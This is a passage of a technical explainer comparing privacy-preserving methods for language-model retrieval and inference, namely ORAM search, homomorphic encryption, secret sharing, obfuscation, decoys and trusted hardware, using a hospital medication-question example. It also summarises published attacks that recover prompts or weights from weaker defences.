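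Each access reads 17 × 4 = 68 blocks, about 272 KB, and writes back the same amount. Downloading the whole collection would take about 268 MB, nearly 500 times as much as the two transfers together. The position map takes two bytes per chunk, or about 131 KB in total. The server needs extra storage, since the tree takes up about 2.1 GB.

### Following a search graph through ORAM

Like PIR, ORAM fetches a record whose number the client already knows, so a graph search needs an ORAM access for every embedding it visits. *Compass* (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) runs such a search over Path ORAM. Each block holds one embedding and its list of links, and the client does all the comparisons, so the server only stores data. A naive search takes thousands of round trips, which Compass reduces to between 8 and 16 with three techniques.

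Directional neighbour filtering reduces the data the client fetches. The client keeps a compressed copy of every embedding, about 1% of the original size. When the search reaches a new entry, the client ranks that entry's neighbours by their compressed copies and fetches only the most promising ones, 12 in the tests. The copies are too coarse to pick the final results but accurate enough to guide the search.

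Speculative neighbour prefetch reduces round trips. The client follows up to 16 candidates at once instead of only the best one, assuming it would reach most of them soon anyway.

The third technique adapts the ORAM itself to graph searches. The client requests many paths in one batch, downloads any bucket they share only once, and delays the write-back until the user has the results. When it would otherwise request the same path twice, it requests a random unvisited one instead. It also pads every batch to a fixed size, so all searches look alike to the server.

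Zhu and colleagues measured what each technique contributes by removing them one at a time and searching the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages over a slow connection. A search took about five times as long without the filtering and about twice as long without the prefetch. With an ordinary Path ORAM in place of the adapted one, the round trips rose from 16 to 2,500 and the search took 209 seconds.

When set to find at least 90% of the true ten nearest neighbours, Compass ranked results as well as an exhaustive comparison of embeddings did on all four test collections.

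| Collection | Embeddings × length | Data per search | Round trips | Memory on the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (images) | 100,000 × 512 | 19.4 MB | 8 | 4.2 MB |
| SIFT1M (images) | 1 million × 128 | 19.5 MB | 10 | 12.4 MB |
| TripClick (health web pages) | 1.5 million × 768 | 381.3 MB | 14 | 58.3 MB |
| MS MARCO (web text) | 8.8 million × 768 | 564.5 MB | 16 | 333.8 MB |

Users waited 0.05 seconds for a LAION search and 0.09 seconds for a SIFT1M search on a connection with a 1-millisecond round trip. On a slower connection, with an 80-millisecond round trip and 400 megabits per second, they waited 0.77 and 1.03 seconds, and a search of MS MARCO took 13 seconds. The hospital's collection is closest in size to LAION, but its data per search could be well above 19 MB because its embeddings are longer and health text may be harder to search. TripClick, a health collection, needed a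 candidate list 16 times as long as LAION's, though it is also much larger.

The hospital has so few records that it would be simpler to keep all the embeddings on its own computer and search them there. They take up 0.2 GB, or 50 MB at one byte per number. The hospital then needs ORAM only for the text, and fetching five chunks sends about 1.4 MB in each direction. Compass makes more sense for someone searching a million items from a phone.

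Compass also protects against a malicious server. Every bucket has a hash (a short fingerprint), and the client stores one hash covering the whole tree, so it detects any altered or outdated block. The server can still see when a request arrives, whether it is a search or an insertion, and roughly how much data the user has. Compass gives each user a separate collection. Every access changes the position map, so the hospital's physicians would all have to go through one program that holds the map. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the round trips may be a problem for systems that chain several searches together, as an agent does.

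### A billion records, and records on disk

Compass's server keeps the ORAM tree in memory. The tree for MS MARCO takes 78 GB, about three times the size of its embeddings, and at that rate a billion embeddings of the same length would need almost 9 TB. Disks are much cheaper, but an ORAM path is slow to read from disk because it consists of many small pieces scattered across the tree. *BiSON* (Das, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a new ORAM that works from disk and uses it to search a billion encrypted embeddings in milliseconds. Its accuracy is comparable to that of ordinary approximate search, and it transfers up to 28 times less data than Compass and answers up to 23.5 times faster. Those are the best cases, and the gain may be smaller on a collection the size of the hospital's.

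Onyx removes the network round trips by running the client's search program on the rented machine, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The index stays on an ordinary solid-state disk because memory is expensive. An index of 20 million Wikipedia passages takes up 64 GB, which would cost about $77 a month in memory at the Google Cloud prices that Rathee and colleagues use. A 187.5 GB slice of disk costs $6.75. The operator can watch every disk read, so the program accesses the disk through ORAM.

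Compass was built to reduce round trips over a network. Inside the TEE, it would read far more data from disk than necessary. Onyx changes both the search and the ORAM. While following the graph, it reads only small blocks of 256 to 512 bytes, each containing an entry's links and a compact version of its embedding. It uses the compact versions to rule out most candidates, then reads full embeddings, up to 3 KB each, for the few that remain. This reduces the data read by a factor of two to five and adds at most 15% more reads.

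The ORAM in Onyx builds on a variant of Path ORAM that reads one block per bucket instead of the whole bucket. Onyx gives each bucket eight branches instead of two, so the tree has a third as many levels and an access needs a third as many reads. The client must write back seven times as often with the wider tree, but each bucket then needs fewer dummy blocks to cover the reads between write-backs. This saving roughly cancels out the extra writing.

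With one processor core and one slice of disk, Onyx handled about 70 searches per second on the Wikipedia index at 12 milliseconds each, and found 90% of the true ten nearest neighbours. Compass in a TEE needed four cores and eight slices for about 50 searches per second at around 160 milliseconds each. Across four collections, Onyx was 2.3 to 12.3 times faster than Compass in a TEE on the same hardware and cost 1.7 to 9.9 times less per search.

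This speed requires more trust in the server. Compass is secure even if the operator controls every part of the server, while Onyx fails if someone breaks into the TEE or works out what it is doing from its timing or memory use. Onyx also needs a separate mechanism to stop an operator from swapping in an old copy of the disk (a rollback attack). It best suits a service that stores private memories for millions of people's agents, because one person's index of a million items needs only 8 MB of search hints in memory, compared with 640 MB for the full index.

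### Calculating on encrypted embeddings

With homomorphic encryption, the server can do the searching itself. In *PRAG*, the server stores encrypted embeddings, sorts them into clusters and builds a search graph for each cluster. It calculates the similarity between an encrypted query and an encrypted record without decrypting either. The hard part is deciding which of two encrypted scores is higher, because the encryption allows only addition and multiplication. PRAG offers two ways around this:

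- PRAG-I replaces the comparison with a polynomial, a formula made up of additions and multiplications that gives roughly the same result. The server needs no help from the client during the search.
- PRAG-II sends the encrypted scores to the client at each stage. The client decrypts them, picks the best candidates and tells the server where to go next.

On 100,000 samples from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions and supporting text, PRAG-I found 72.45% of the true ten nearest neighbours in 1.29 seconds and transferred 4.1 MB. PRAG-II found 74.45% in 7.91 seconds and transferred 78.5 MB.

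Encrypted arithmetic can change the ranking because every result is slightly off. The encryption scheme adds random noise, rounding adds further error, and PRAG-I's polynomial is only an approximation. Suppose two records have true scores of 0.812 and 0.809. Errors of −0.002 and +0.002 would change these to 0.810 and 0.811, putting the wrong record first. The errors also vary between records because the server may reach one after more calculations than another. PRAG uses encryption settings that keep the errors smaller than the score gaps that matter, but it cannot reliably order records whose scores are closer than that.

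PRAG-II compares decrypted scores, yet it gained only two percentage points, so most of the missing results must have another cause. The search covers only a few clusters, and PRAG deliberately builds a less thorough index to limit the noise. Compass found at least 90% on a different collection of the same size.

Homomorphic encryption doesn't hide the access pattern either. PRAG-I's client tells the server which clusters to search, and the server sees every step of the search through the graph. *PRAG* reports an attack that recovered 34.7% of the graph's links from 10,000 observed queries when there was no defence. PRAG-I can defend against this by adding dummy searches and periodically rebuilding the index under fresh encryption. With 30% dummy searches and a rebuild every 1,000 queries, the attack recovered 1.1% of the links, and searches took 1.28 times as long. The first build of the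 index took 398 seconds, so frequent rebuilding adds considerable computing time. *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026) treats the choice of clusters as a leak by itself, because similar queries may lead to overlapping clusters.

### Encryption that keeps distances

A less compute-intensive approach scrambles the embeddings but roughly preserves the distances between them, so the server can run an ordinary search. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, ppRAG, in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*. It multiplies each embedding by a secret number s and adds random noise. The length of the noise is at most ⅜·s·β for a stored embedding and ⅛·s·β for a query, where the user chooses β.

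The noise can therefore shift the distance between a query and a record by at most ½·s·β. If one record is closer to the query than another by more than β, the gap after scaling is more than s·β, so two shifts of ½·s·β cannot reverse their order. The noise can shift the distance between two stored records by up to ¾·s·β, so the order of these distances is not guaranteed in the same way. This is deliberate, because it limits what the server can learn about how records are related. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) acknowledges that in the standard form of this encryption, the server can calculate the distance between any two encrypted records and map out which ones are related. ppRAG makes this map less accurate but does not eliminate it. Splitting the noise equally between queries and records would allow a shift of up to ½·s·β between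 two stored records.

ppRAG encrypts 2,339 embeddings per second, compared with the 250 to 300 reported for the homomorphic encryption in RemoteRAG. The privacy it buys is partial. Ye and colleagues ran a program that reconstructs text from embeddings. On a scale of 0 to 100 for matching phrases, its score dropped from 83 to 12 after encryption, but about half of the individual words still matched. Many of these may be common words like "the", though a single drug name would be enough to give away a patient's treatment.

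ppRAG also adds noise to each query before encrypting it, so the server cannot easily recognise repeated questions. To keep the true top ten out of 100,000, the client then has to fetch 571 records at the stronger of two noise settings and 108 at the weaker. At 4 KB per chunk, 571 records would come to about 2.3 MB. The best value of β also depends on the collection and the embedding model, so each user has to tune it.

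The server still ranks the records and returns them, which is all SAGE needs. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE on Quiver, a search system that uses the standard form of this encryption. The noise harmed the search much more than the attack. At the strongest noise setting, Quiver found only 76.9% of the true 100 nearest medical questions, while SAGE's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 46.9%. ppRAG's noisy queries might blur the pattern further, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination.

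*MESS* (2026) is a compromise between this and ORAM. It lets the server learn something from each search but limits how well the server can tell two queries apart. In exchange, it needs only one round of messages.

### Where the encryption ends

*PRAG* promises "end-to-end confidentiality" for documents and queries, but this covers only the search server, which never sees readable text. After the search, the client decrypts the passages and sends them to the language model as plaintext. The prototype used Qwen-3, an open model that an organisation can run on its own machines without sending the text elsewhere. The hospital's assistant calls a proprietary model on rented processors, so the model's host receives the medication list in readable form right after step 1.

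Text can also leak before the search begins. The PRAG prototype creates its embeddings with an OpenAI model, so a hospital that copied this setup would send OpenAI its unencrypted records and questions. The running example avoids this because the embedding model runs on the hospital's own computer.

ppRAG, too, puts the decrypted files straight into the model's prompt. For Compass, Zhu and colleagues suggest passing the results to a model on the user's own machine, or to one that the user and a server run together under secure inference.

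## How can cryptography run a language model on a prompt that the operator cannot read?

The hospital's assistant has to put the patient's medication list into a prompt for a model that runs on someone else's processors. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption (HE) both let the operator of those processors run the model without being able to read the prompt. MPC divides the work among several machines, while HE does it all on one. Both handle addition and multiplication efficiently but almost everything else inefficiently, so their overhead depends on which operations the language model uses.

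### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Llama-3-8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights, uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers.

Attention lets each token draw on the others. The layer puts the tokens' lists into a matrix X, one row per token, and multiplies X by three weight matrices to get the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. It then computes

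softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V,

where d is the length of a key. The product Q·Kᵀ gives every pair of tokens a score, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

The feed-forward part multiplies each token's list of numbers by a weight matrix that widens it, to 14,336 numbers in Llama-3-8B. It then passes the numbers through a smooth function, GELU in many older models and SiLU in Llama, and uses another matrix multiplication to shrink the list back to 4,096 numbers. Before each part, a normalisation step rescales the list by its typical size, which requires a square root and a division.

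Matrix products need only additions and multiplications, but softmax, GELU and normalisation also need exponentials, comparisons, divisions and square roots. These non-linear steps took up most of the running time in early systems. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an MPC baseline that spent over 85% of its time on them, and a system called Iron that spent about 60%.

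### Multiplying numbers that nobody holds

MPC for language models usually starts from additive secret sharing. To share the number 7 between two servers, a client picks a random number below 1,000, say 641, and gives it to server 1. Server 2 gets 366, because 641 + 366 = 1,007, which leaves 7 when all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. Either share alone is a random number. If the servers also hold shares of 12, each can add its own two shares to get a share of 19, without exchanging any messages.

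Multiplying is harder, because the product of two sums contains cross terms that neither server can compute alone. The usual solution is a multiplication triple (or Beaver triple), which consists of random numbers a and b and their product c. Someone prepares it before the run and gives each server a share of all three. To multiply x = 7 by w = 12, the servers subtract a from x and b from w, using their shares, and show each other the results. Both now know d = x − a and e = w − b, and since x = a + d and w = b + e,

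x·w = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Each server computes its share of the first three terms, and server 1 adds d·e.

| Quantity | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum, modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 641 | 366 | 7 |
| w | 255 | 757 | 12 |
| a | 512 | 526 | 38 |
| b | 874 | 217 | 91 |
| c = a·b | 903 | 555 | 458 |
| d = x − a (both servers see the sum) | 129 | 840 | 969 |
| e = w − b (both servers see the sum) | 381 | 540 | 921 |
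| Product | 810 | 274 | 84 |

The servers learn nothing about x from seeing 969, because a was random and they never use it again. The same method works for whole matrices, and each matrix product takes one exchange of messages, regardless of the matrices' size. If both servers are allowed to know the weights, they can multiply their shares of the prompt by the weights without any exchange.

Rounding causes trouble even here. Servers store fractions as whole numbers, for example 1.5 as 150 and 2.25 as 225, so a product has twice as many decimal places and the servers have to drop the extra digits. If each server shortens its own share, the result can be wrong. To drop the last digit of 84, server 1 would cut 810 to 81 and server 2 would cut 274 to 27, which add up to 108 instead of 8. The result is 100 too high because the original shares add up to 1,084, which wraps around at 1,000 to give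 84. To correct the error, the servers have to use a comparison to find out whether their shares wrapped around, without revealing anything else.

### Why every curve needs messages

A server can't apply a curve such as GELU to its share, because the GELU of a sum isn't the sum of the GELUs. MPC systems approximate the curve in pieces. GELU is almost zero for very negative inputs and almost equal to its input for large ones, so they need a polynomial only for the short range around zero. The servers must not learn which piece the input falls in, so they compute every piece, produce secret-shared bits that mark the right one, multiply each piece by its bit, and add the results.

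Softmax needs more steps. In many systems, the servers first find the largest score through a knockout tournament of comparisons and subtract it from every score. For 3,000 scores, the tournament has 12 rounds. The servers then approximate the exponential of each score x by (1 + x/2ʳ) raised to the power 2ʳ. For r = 8 and x = −1, this gives 0.3672, while the true value is 0.3679. The approximation takes eight squarings, which must be done one after another, and the servers then have to divide each result by their sum.

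Some systems replace the model's nonlinear functions with simpler ones. MPCFormer replaces GELU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5. This takes a single squaring, but it gives 0.5 at x = 0, where GELU gives 0. The model's owner has to retrain it to make up for such errors.

Function secret sharing cuts the number of messages. Before the run, a dealer picks a random mask r for each number x and gives each server a key. During the run, the servers reveal only x + r, which looks random. Each server then applies its key to that value on its own and gets a share of the answer to a question such as "is x below 5?". SIGMA, a two-server system from 2024, runs this on graphics processors. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reduces every curve to the same two operations, a batch of comparisons and a lookup that returns shares of the coefficients for the right piece. It runs BERT (an older, much smaller model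 that classifies text) and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA from start to finish, with 9% to 16% less traffic during the run. Each mask can be used only once, because if two numbers x and y had the same mask, subtracting the revealed values would give x − y.

Generating text multiplies the delay, because each new token depends on the one before, while the tokens of a prompt can go through the model together and share the same rounds of messages. If each layer took 50 rounds, a model with 80 layers, like Llama-3-70B, would take 4,000 rounds per token. With a 50-millisecond round trip, that comes to 200 seconds of waiting per token and almost 17 hours for a 300-token answer. Servers in the same data centre, with a round trip of half a millisecond, would wait 2 seconds per token.

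### Who computes with whom

In a two-party system, the client's own computer is one of the two machines. The hospital would need to trust nobody else and would learn nothing about the model's weights, but its computer would have to stay connected and keep working throughout. The two machines also exchange a lot of data. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that two such systems, Iron and BOLT, sent about 285 GB and 60 GB respectively. Sending 60 GB over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 80 minutes. The paper also reports that BumbleBee, a more efficient two-party system, takes about 8 minutes per token on ordinary processors to run LLaMA-7B, Meta's model with 7 billion weights.

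The alternative is for the client to split the prompt into shares and send them to several servers with different operators. The client can then go offline until it combines the results into the answer. *Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses three servers and needs no triples. It splits each number into three shares, x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and gives each server a different two of them. Multiplying two shared numbers produces nine cross terms, and for each term at least one server holds both factors. Puma generated a token with LLaMA-7B in less than 5 minutes. However, any two of its servers could reconstruct the prompt by colluding, which a contract can forbid but no calculation can detect.

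The fastest recent design, described in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026), does not keep the model's weights secret. It splits the work between two servers, which may misbehave in any way as long as they don't collude. The client checks the answer against information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. The design is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, which offers no such check, and the servers do no more work than the original model requires. It can run Llama-2-70B with 179 MB of storage on the client, whereas the model takes up 140 GB. The hospital could use this design with an open model of about the same size, but not with the proprietary model it has now.

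Published speeds for MPC are hard to compare because each team picks its own machines, network and model. So in *Private Transformer-Based Model Inference*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked which earlier results they could reproduce and reran representative systems under standardized settings. They recommend different protocols for different settings, since reducing computation often means sending more data or losing accuracy. Most evaluations of cryptographic inference also stop at models of BERT's size, according to *From Models to Services* (2026).

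### Computing on encrypted numbers

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the hospital would encrypt its prompt, send it to the server and decrypt the answer. The server would compute that answer without the hospital's help. Most FHE systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. Like SimplePIR, CKKS uses small random errors to hide numbers. It treats those errors as part of the rounding, so its results are always slightly off.

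One CKKS ciphertext holds a long list of numbers, 32,768 at common settings. The server can add two encrypted lists, multiply them position by position, or rotate a list, and it has to build a matrix product from these operations. To multiply (1, 2, 3, 4) by (5, 6, 7, 8) and add up the results, the server first multiplies by position and gets (5, 12, 21, 32). It adds a copy of this list rotated by two places and gets (26, 44, 26, 44). It then adds a copy of the new list rotated by one place and gets 70 in every position. Because rotations are slow, much of the research is about arranging a model's numbers so that fewer are needed.

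CKKS also limits how many multiplications the server can do in a row. It scales fractions up to whole numbers, as MPC does, so the server has to scale each product back down, which shortens the modulus, the large number at which all the arithmetic wraps around. After a fixed number of multiplications, the modulus is too short for another. The server then has to "bootstrap" the ciphertext, which means running the decryption formula under encryption, with an encrypted copy of the key, to get a fresh ciphertext of the same numbers. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured one bootstrap at 18.8 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

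CKKS cannot compare numbers directly, and it cannot compute exponentials or square roots. The server replaces each curve with a polynomial that is accurate over a limited range. A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, which means more multiplications and more bootstraps. For softmax, systems shrink the scores first and undo the shrinking afterwards, using the identity

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / (softmax(x)₁² + … + softmax(x)ₙ²).

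Squaring each softmax output and dividing by the sum of the squares gives the softmax of scores twice as large. For example, (0.25, 0.75) becomes (0.0625, 0.5625) after squaring and (0.1, 0.9) after dividing. The polynomial therefore only has to be accurate for small scores, because these steps can extend its result to larger ones.

A value outside the expected range can ruin the result. The sum 1 + x + x²/2 + … + x⁶/720 gives 0.3681 for exp(−1), very close to the true 0.3679, but it gives about 847 for exp(−10), which is almost zero. The server can't detect this error because the value is encrypted. Language models produce outliers, often in the same few positions of every token's list. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces them without retraining the model, partly by applying a geometric rotation to the lists, which mixes the positions. Such a rotation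 can turn (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 9.7) into (4.95, −4.55, −4.85, 5.05), which lowers the largest value from 9.7 to 5.05. The method also puts a few fixed tokens in front of the prompt to absorb the extreme values that the first tokens tend to cause.

In large models under CKKS, multiplying by the weights takes longer than the non-linear steps. The timings for Llama-3-8B in *MOAI* (2026) add up to about 24 seconds per layer, of which multiplying by the weights takes about 18, the bootstraps about 3.4 and the SiLU curve 0.8. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these multiplications took 41.4 seconds per layer with an earlier way of arranging the numbers. The server spent 30.3 of those seconds converting the unencrypted weights into a format it could multiply with ciphertexts. A new arrangement that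 reuses the converted weights took 5.3 seconds. The team also added random errors to an unencrypted model to see how much it could tolerate, then tried less accurate polynomials. These shortened the SiLU step from 0.36 to 0.15 seconds, but the whole feed-forward part only from 4.30 to 3.98.

The server also has to choose each next token without seeing the probabilities. MOAI finds the most likely of Llama-3's 128,256 tokens under encryption in 2.5 seconds. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) instead draws a token at random, by adding up the encrypted probabilities in vocabulary order until the total passes a random number. A small error can shift the choice to a neighbouring token, so the order of the vocabulary matters.

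### How fast encrypted inference has become

In *Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) review 20 CKKS systems that run language models of up to 8 billion weights from start to finish. Only about a fifth of the implementations run a standard model on a fully encrypted prompt without retraining the model or replacing parts of it, and these keep most of the model's accuracy. Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, so an answer that normally takes five seconds would take about 14 hours. They conclude that the method works in principle but is still impractical for many applications where a person waits for the answer.

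Speeds have improved quickly in 2026. Three systems report times for the whole of Llama-3-8B on the same kind of task, a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens:

- Themis, the system of Fan and colleagues, took 366.4 seconds on one H100. The older THOR design took 1,651.9 seconds on the same processor.
- TurboFHE took 85.3 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics processor, and 21.6 seconds on eight. It works out by itself how to split the computation among the processors.
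- Sylph, a later version of the system of Park and colleagues, took 116 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 and 20 seconds on eight, according to the comparison by You and colleagues.

These times cover reading the prompt. Writing the answer takes additional time for each token and requires the server to keep an encrypted KV cache. *Cachemir* (2026) introduced one that allowed Llama-3-8B to produce a token in under 100 seconds on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU. The first version of Park and colleagues' system needed 33 seconds per token with Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 consumer GPUs. In later conference slides, they reported 15 seconds to the first token and 1 second for each further token on eight newer RTX 5090s.

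| System | Machines | Model | Reading a 128-token encrypted prompt | Each token of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (Puma) | Three servers | LLaMA-7B | – | Under 5 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Client and server, ordinary processors | LLaMA-7B | – | About 8 minutes |
| *Cachemir* | One A100 | Llama-3-8B | – | Under 100 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues (Themis) | One H100 | Llama-3-8B | 366.4 seconds | – |
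| You and colleagues (TurboFHE) | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | Llama-3-8B | 21.6 seconds | – |
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Eight RTX 4090 | Llama-2-7B | 85 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Park and colleagues, later slides | Eight RTX 5090 | 7 to 8 billion weights | 15 seconds | 1 second |

One second per token is slow but usable, although it ties up eight processors for a single user. The limit on how much of the prompt can be encrypted is a bigger obstacle. Park and colleagues handle up to 4,096 tokens but encrypt only the last 128, and process the rest beforehand without encryption. The hospital's first search alone returns five chunks of the patient's records, about 2,000 tokens, all of which need encrypting. The hospital could leave the public passages unencrypted, but passages about fluconazole and warfarin would reveal the topic of the question to the model company. The model is also nearly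 nine times as large as the ones in the table.

The network matters much less for CKKS than for MPC. A 128-token prompt is represented by 524,288 numbers, which fill 16 ciphertexts. At Cachemir's settings a full-size ciphertext takes up to 29 MB, so the hospital would send at most about 460 MB for the prompt, and less if it starts with shorter ciphertexts. It also has to send the server some large keys once, for rotations and bootstraps. In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) see FHE as the long-term goal and expect services to rely on trusted hardware until that goal is reached.

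### Shuffling the numbers instead of encrypting them

Several designs avoid most of this overhead by disguising the numbers and then computing on them in the ordinary way. The simplest disguise is shuffling. GELU treats each number separately, so a machine can apply it to a shuffled list, and whoever knows the order can put the results back in order. Softmax also works on a shuffled list, because the sum in its denominator doesn't depend on the order. *PermLLM* (2024) combines secret sharing for the matrix products with shuffling for functions such as GELU and softmax, and aims to generate each token in about 3 seconds even over a long-distance connection. It notes that with at least 32 attention heads, an attacker would have to guess among more than 32! orders, about 2.6 × 10³⁵. *CENTAUR* (2024) tested known attacks on a similar design. The attacks recovered up to 90% of the text from unprotected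 intermediate values but only garbled text from shuffled ones.

An attacker doesn't need to guess the order of a shuffled list, though, because shuffling doesn't change which numbers are in it. Suppose the server holds the shuffled list (0.8, 0.3, −1.2). An attacker with a copy of the model can run every token in the vocabulary through it, sort the numbers in each result, and look for one that sorts to (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8), then move on to the next position, much as in the attack on the KV cache by Luo and colleagues. According to *Cascade*, by Ritual, a company that developed both an attack of this kind and a rival design, the attack broke PermLLM, Centaur and STIP. The rival design, also called Cascade, splits the tokens among several machines so that none of them sees the whole list, which again depends on the machines not colluding.

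PermLLM partly addresses this by showing the shuffled numbers to the user, who already knows the prompt, but that puts the model's weights at risk instead. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered a model's weights almost exactly from shuffled values, using about $1 of queries.

Shuffling doesn't protect a stored KV cache either. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attacker who sends its own 2,048-token prompt and uses the result to work out how the service disguises its cache. The attacker then recovered every token in other users' prompts, though not always in the right order. The attack also worked on caches taken from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, while it was serving requests. The attack relies on the service using the same secret to protect different requests.

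### Adding noise and mixing tokens

Other designs change the numbers themselves. The client might replace tokens with similar ones, blend the lists of numbers that represent several tokens, add random noise, or renumber the vocabulary with a secret code. Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) attacked nine defences of this kind in *DeepInvert*. Their attacker imitates the defence on public text and trains a model on the resulting pairs of disguised and original tokens. It then trains the model further on the user's own disguised text, rewarding it for consistent guesses when parts of the input are hidden. Earlier attacks lacked this second stage. Against ObfusLM, a defence from 2025, the attack recovered 73.5% of tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack.

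On medical questions sent to Llama-3-8B with a weaker setting of ObfusLM, the attack recovered 80.4% of tokens. In one example it correctly recovered that the patient was a 32-year-old woman in an emergency department with a history of depression "treated with fluoxetine", but it got her temperature and pulse wrong. Some defences that add noise did hold up when the model only had to classify a sentence. When the model had to write text, Huang and colleagues found that any disguise that left enough information for the model also left enough for the attacker.

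Two designs from March 2026 try to make the disguise harder to undo. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) disguises the weights along with the tokens. The model still works, but every intermediate value is transformed and noisy. An attacker who has the disguised weights can try to match them row by row against the originals. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) multiplies the matrix H of token lists by a secret matrix A. A processor multiplies A·H by the weights W and returns A·H·W, and the owner of A undoes the mixing to get H·W. If the entries of H were normally distributed random numbers, infinitely many pairs of A and H would fit the A·H that the processor receives, but real token lists have structure that an attacker might exploit. Neither design has the kind of proof that backs MPC or CKKS, so confidence in them depends on which attacks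 people have tried.

### Hiding a prompt among decoys

A client can also hide its prompt among other prompts, without changing the model. In Mai, Gao and colleagues' *SharedRequest* (2026), the client splits a prompt into a general instruction, such as "Can a patient on drug A take drug B?", and the private details, here warfarin and fluconazole. It encrypts the details so that only the model company can read them, adds plausible alternatives, and sends everything to a middleman called the noise sampler. The sampler groups requests with the same instruction from many users, builds decoy prompts from the alternatives, discards implausible combinations, and forwards the shuffled batch. The model company answers every prompt in the batch and masks each answer so that only the right user can read it.

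The sampler sees the instruction and the list of alternatives but not the true details. The model company sees readable prompts but doesn't know who sent them or which are real. The details stay private only if the two don't collude. Mai and colleagues report answers over 20% better than those of earlier methods that add noise to each prompt. They also report that sharing decoys among users with the same instruction made the cost per query up to 5.6 times lower.

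Decoys work best for short, common questions. For a prompt with ten private details and ten alternatives for each, the formula in *SharedRequest* shows that 73 random combinations out of the 10¹⁰ possible are enough for every alternative to appear at least once with 95% probability. But the model company would then have to process 73 prompts for one question, and hardly anyone else would be sending the same instruction to share the computation. The hospital's prompt also contains chunks of a patient's record. Each decoy would need an equally convincing set of diagnoses, doses and laboratory results that fit together, and the real record would still be in the batch for the model company to read.

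## How does trusted hardware run a model on data that the operator cannot read?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the processor read the data but is designed to keep everyone else out, including the company that owns the machine. Because the model runs on unencrypted data, it usually loses between 1% and 40% of its speed, but the hospital has to trust the chip makers. Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing hide data even from the processors that compute on it, which makes the model run thousands of times slower.

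For the hospital's assistant, the model company would rent machines with a TEE in both the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU). The assistant could then send the medication list to the model, and the cloud company that owns the machines would see only encrypted data.

### Starting a machine that its owner cannot inspect

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor stops the operator's hypervisor from reading the customer's memory. As Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, each machine gets its own temporary key, which the hypervisor never has. A circuit in the processor uses the key to encrypt data going to the memory chips and decrypt it coming back. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP.

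Encrypted memory would be useless if the operator could start the machine with software that copies every prompt to a disk. The hardware therefore records what starts. It computes a hash of the first component before running it, each component does the same for the next, and every hash goes into a running value that software can extend but not reset:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next component).

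In a toy version, H multiplies the old value by 31, adds the new hash and keeps the last three digits. If the firmware, operating system and model server have the hashes 412, 87 and 305, the running value starts at 0 and becomes 412, then 859, then 934. If a change to the operating system makes its hash 88, the values become 412, 860 and 965. Real hash functions have so many possible outputs that nobody can design altered software that produces the approved final value. Engineers call the procedure measured boot and the final value a measurement.

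### The link to the GPU

The GPU is a separate device, so the operator could tap its connection to the main processor. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with the H100 and kept it in the newer Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300. When an H100 starts, a small security processor on it checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware. The GPU driver inside the confidential virtual machine then agrees on a secret with the GPU, and both derive separate keys for commands and data.

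The confidential virtual machine encrypts data and puts it in ordinary shared memory. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, where it is stored as plaintext. A firewall keeps the rest of the machine out of that region, but NVIDIA does not claim to stop an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the memory inside.

Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this design from patents and intercepted messages, because NVIDIA publishes only overviews and keeps most of the firmware closed. A customer can check that a GPU is genuine but can do little to check how it works.

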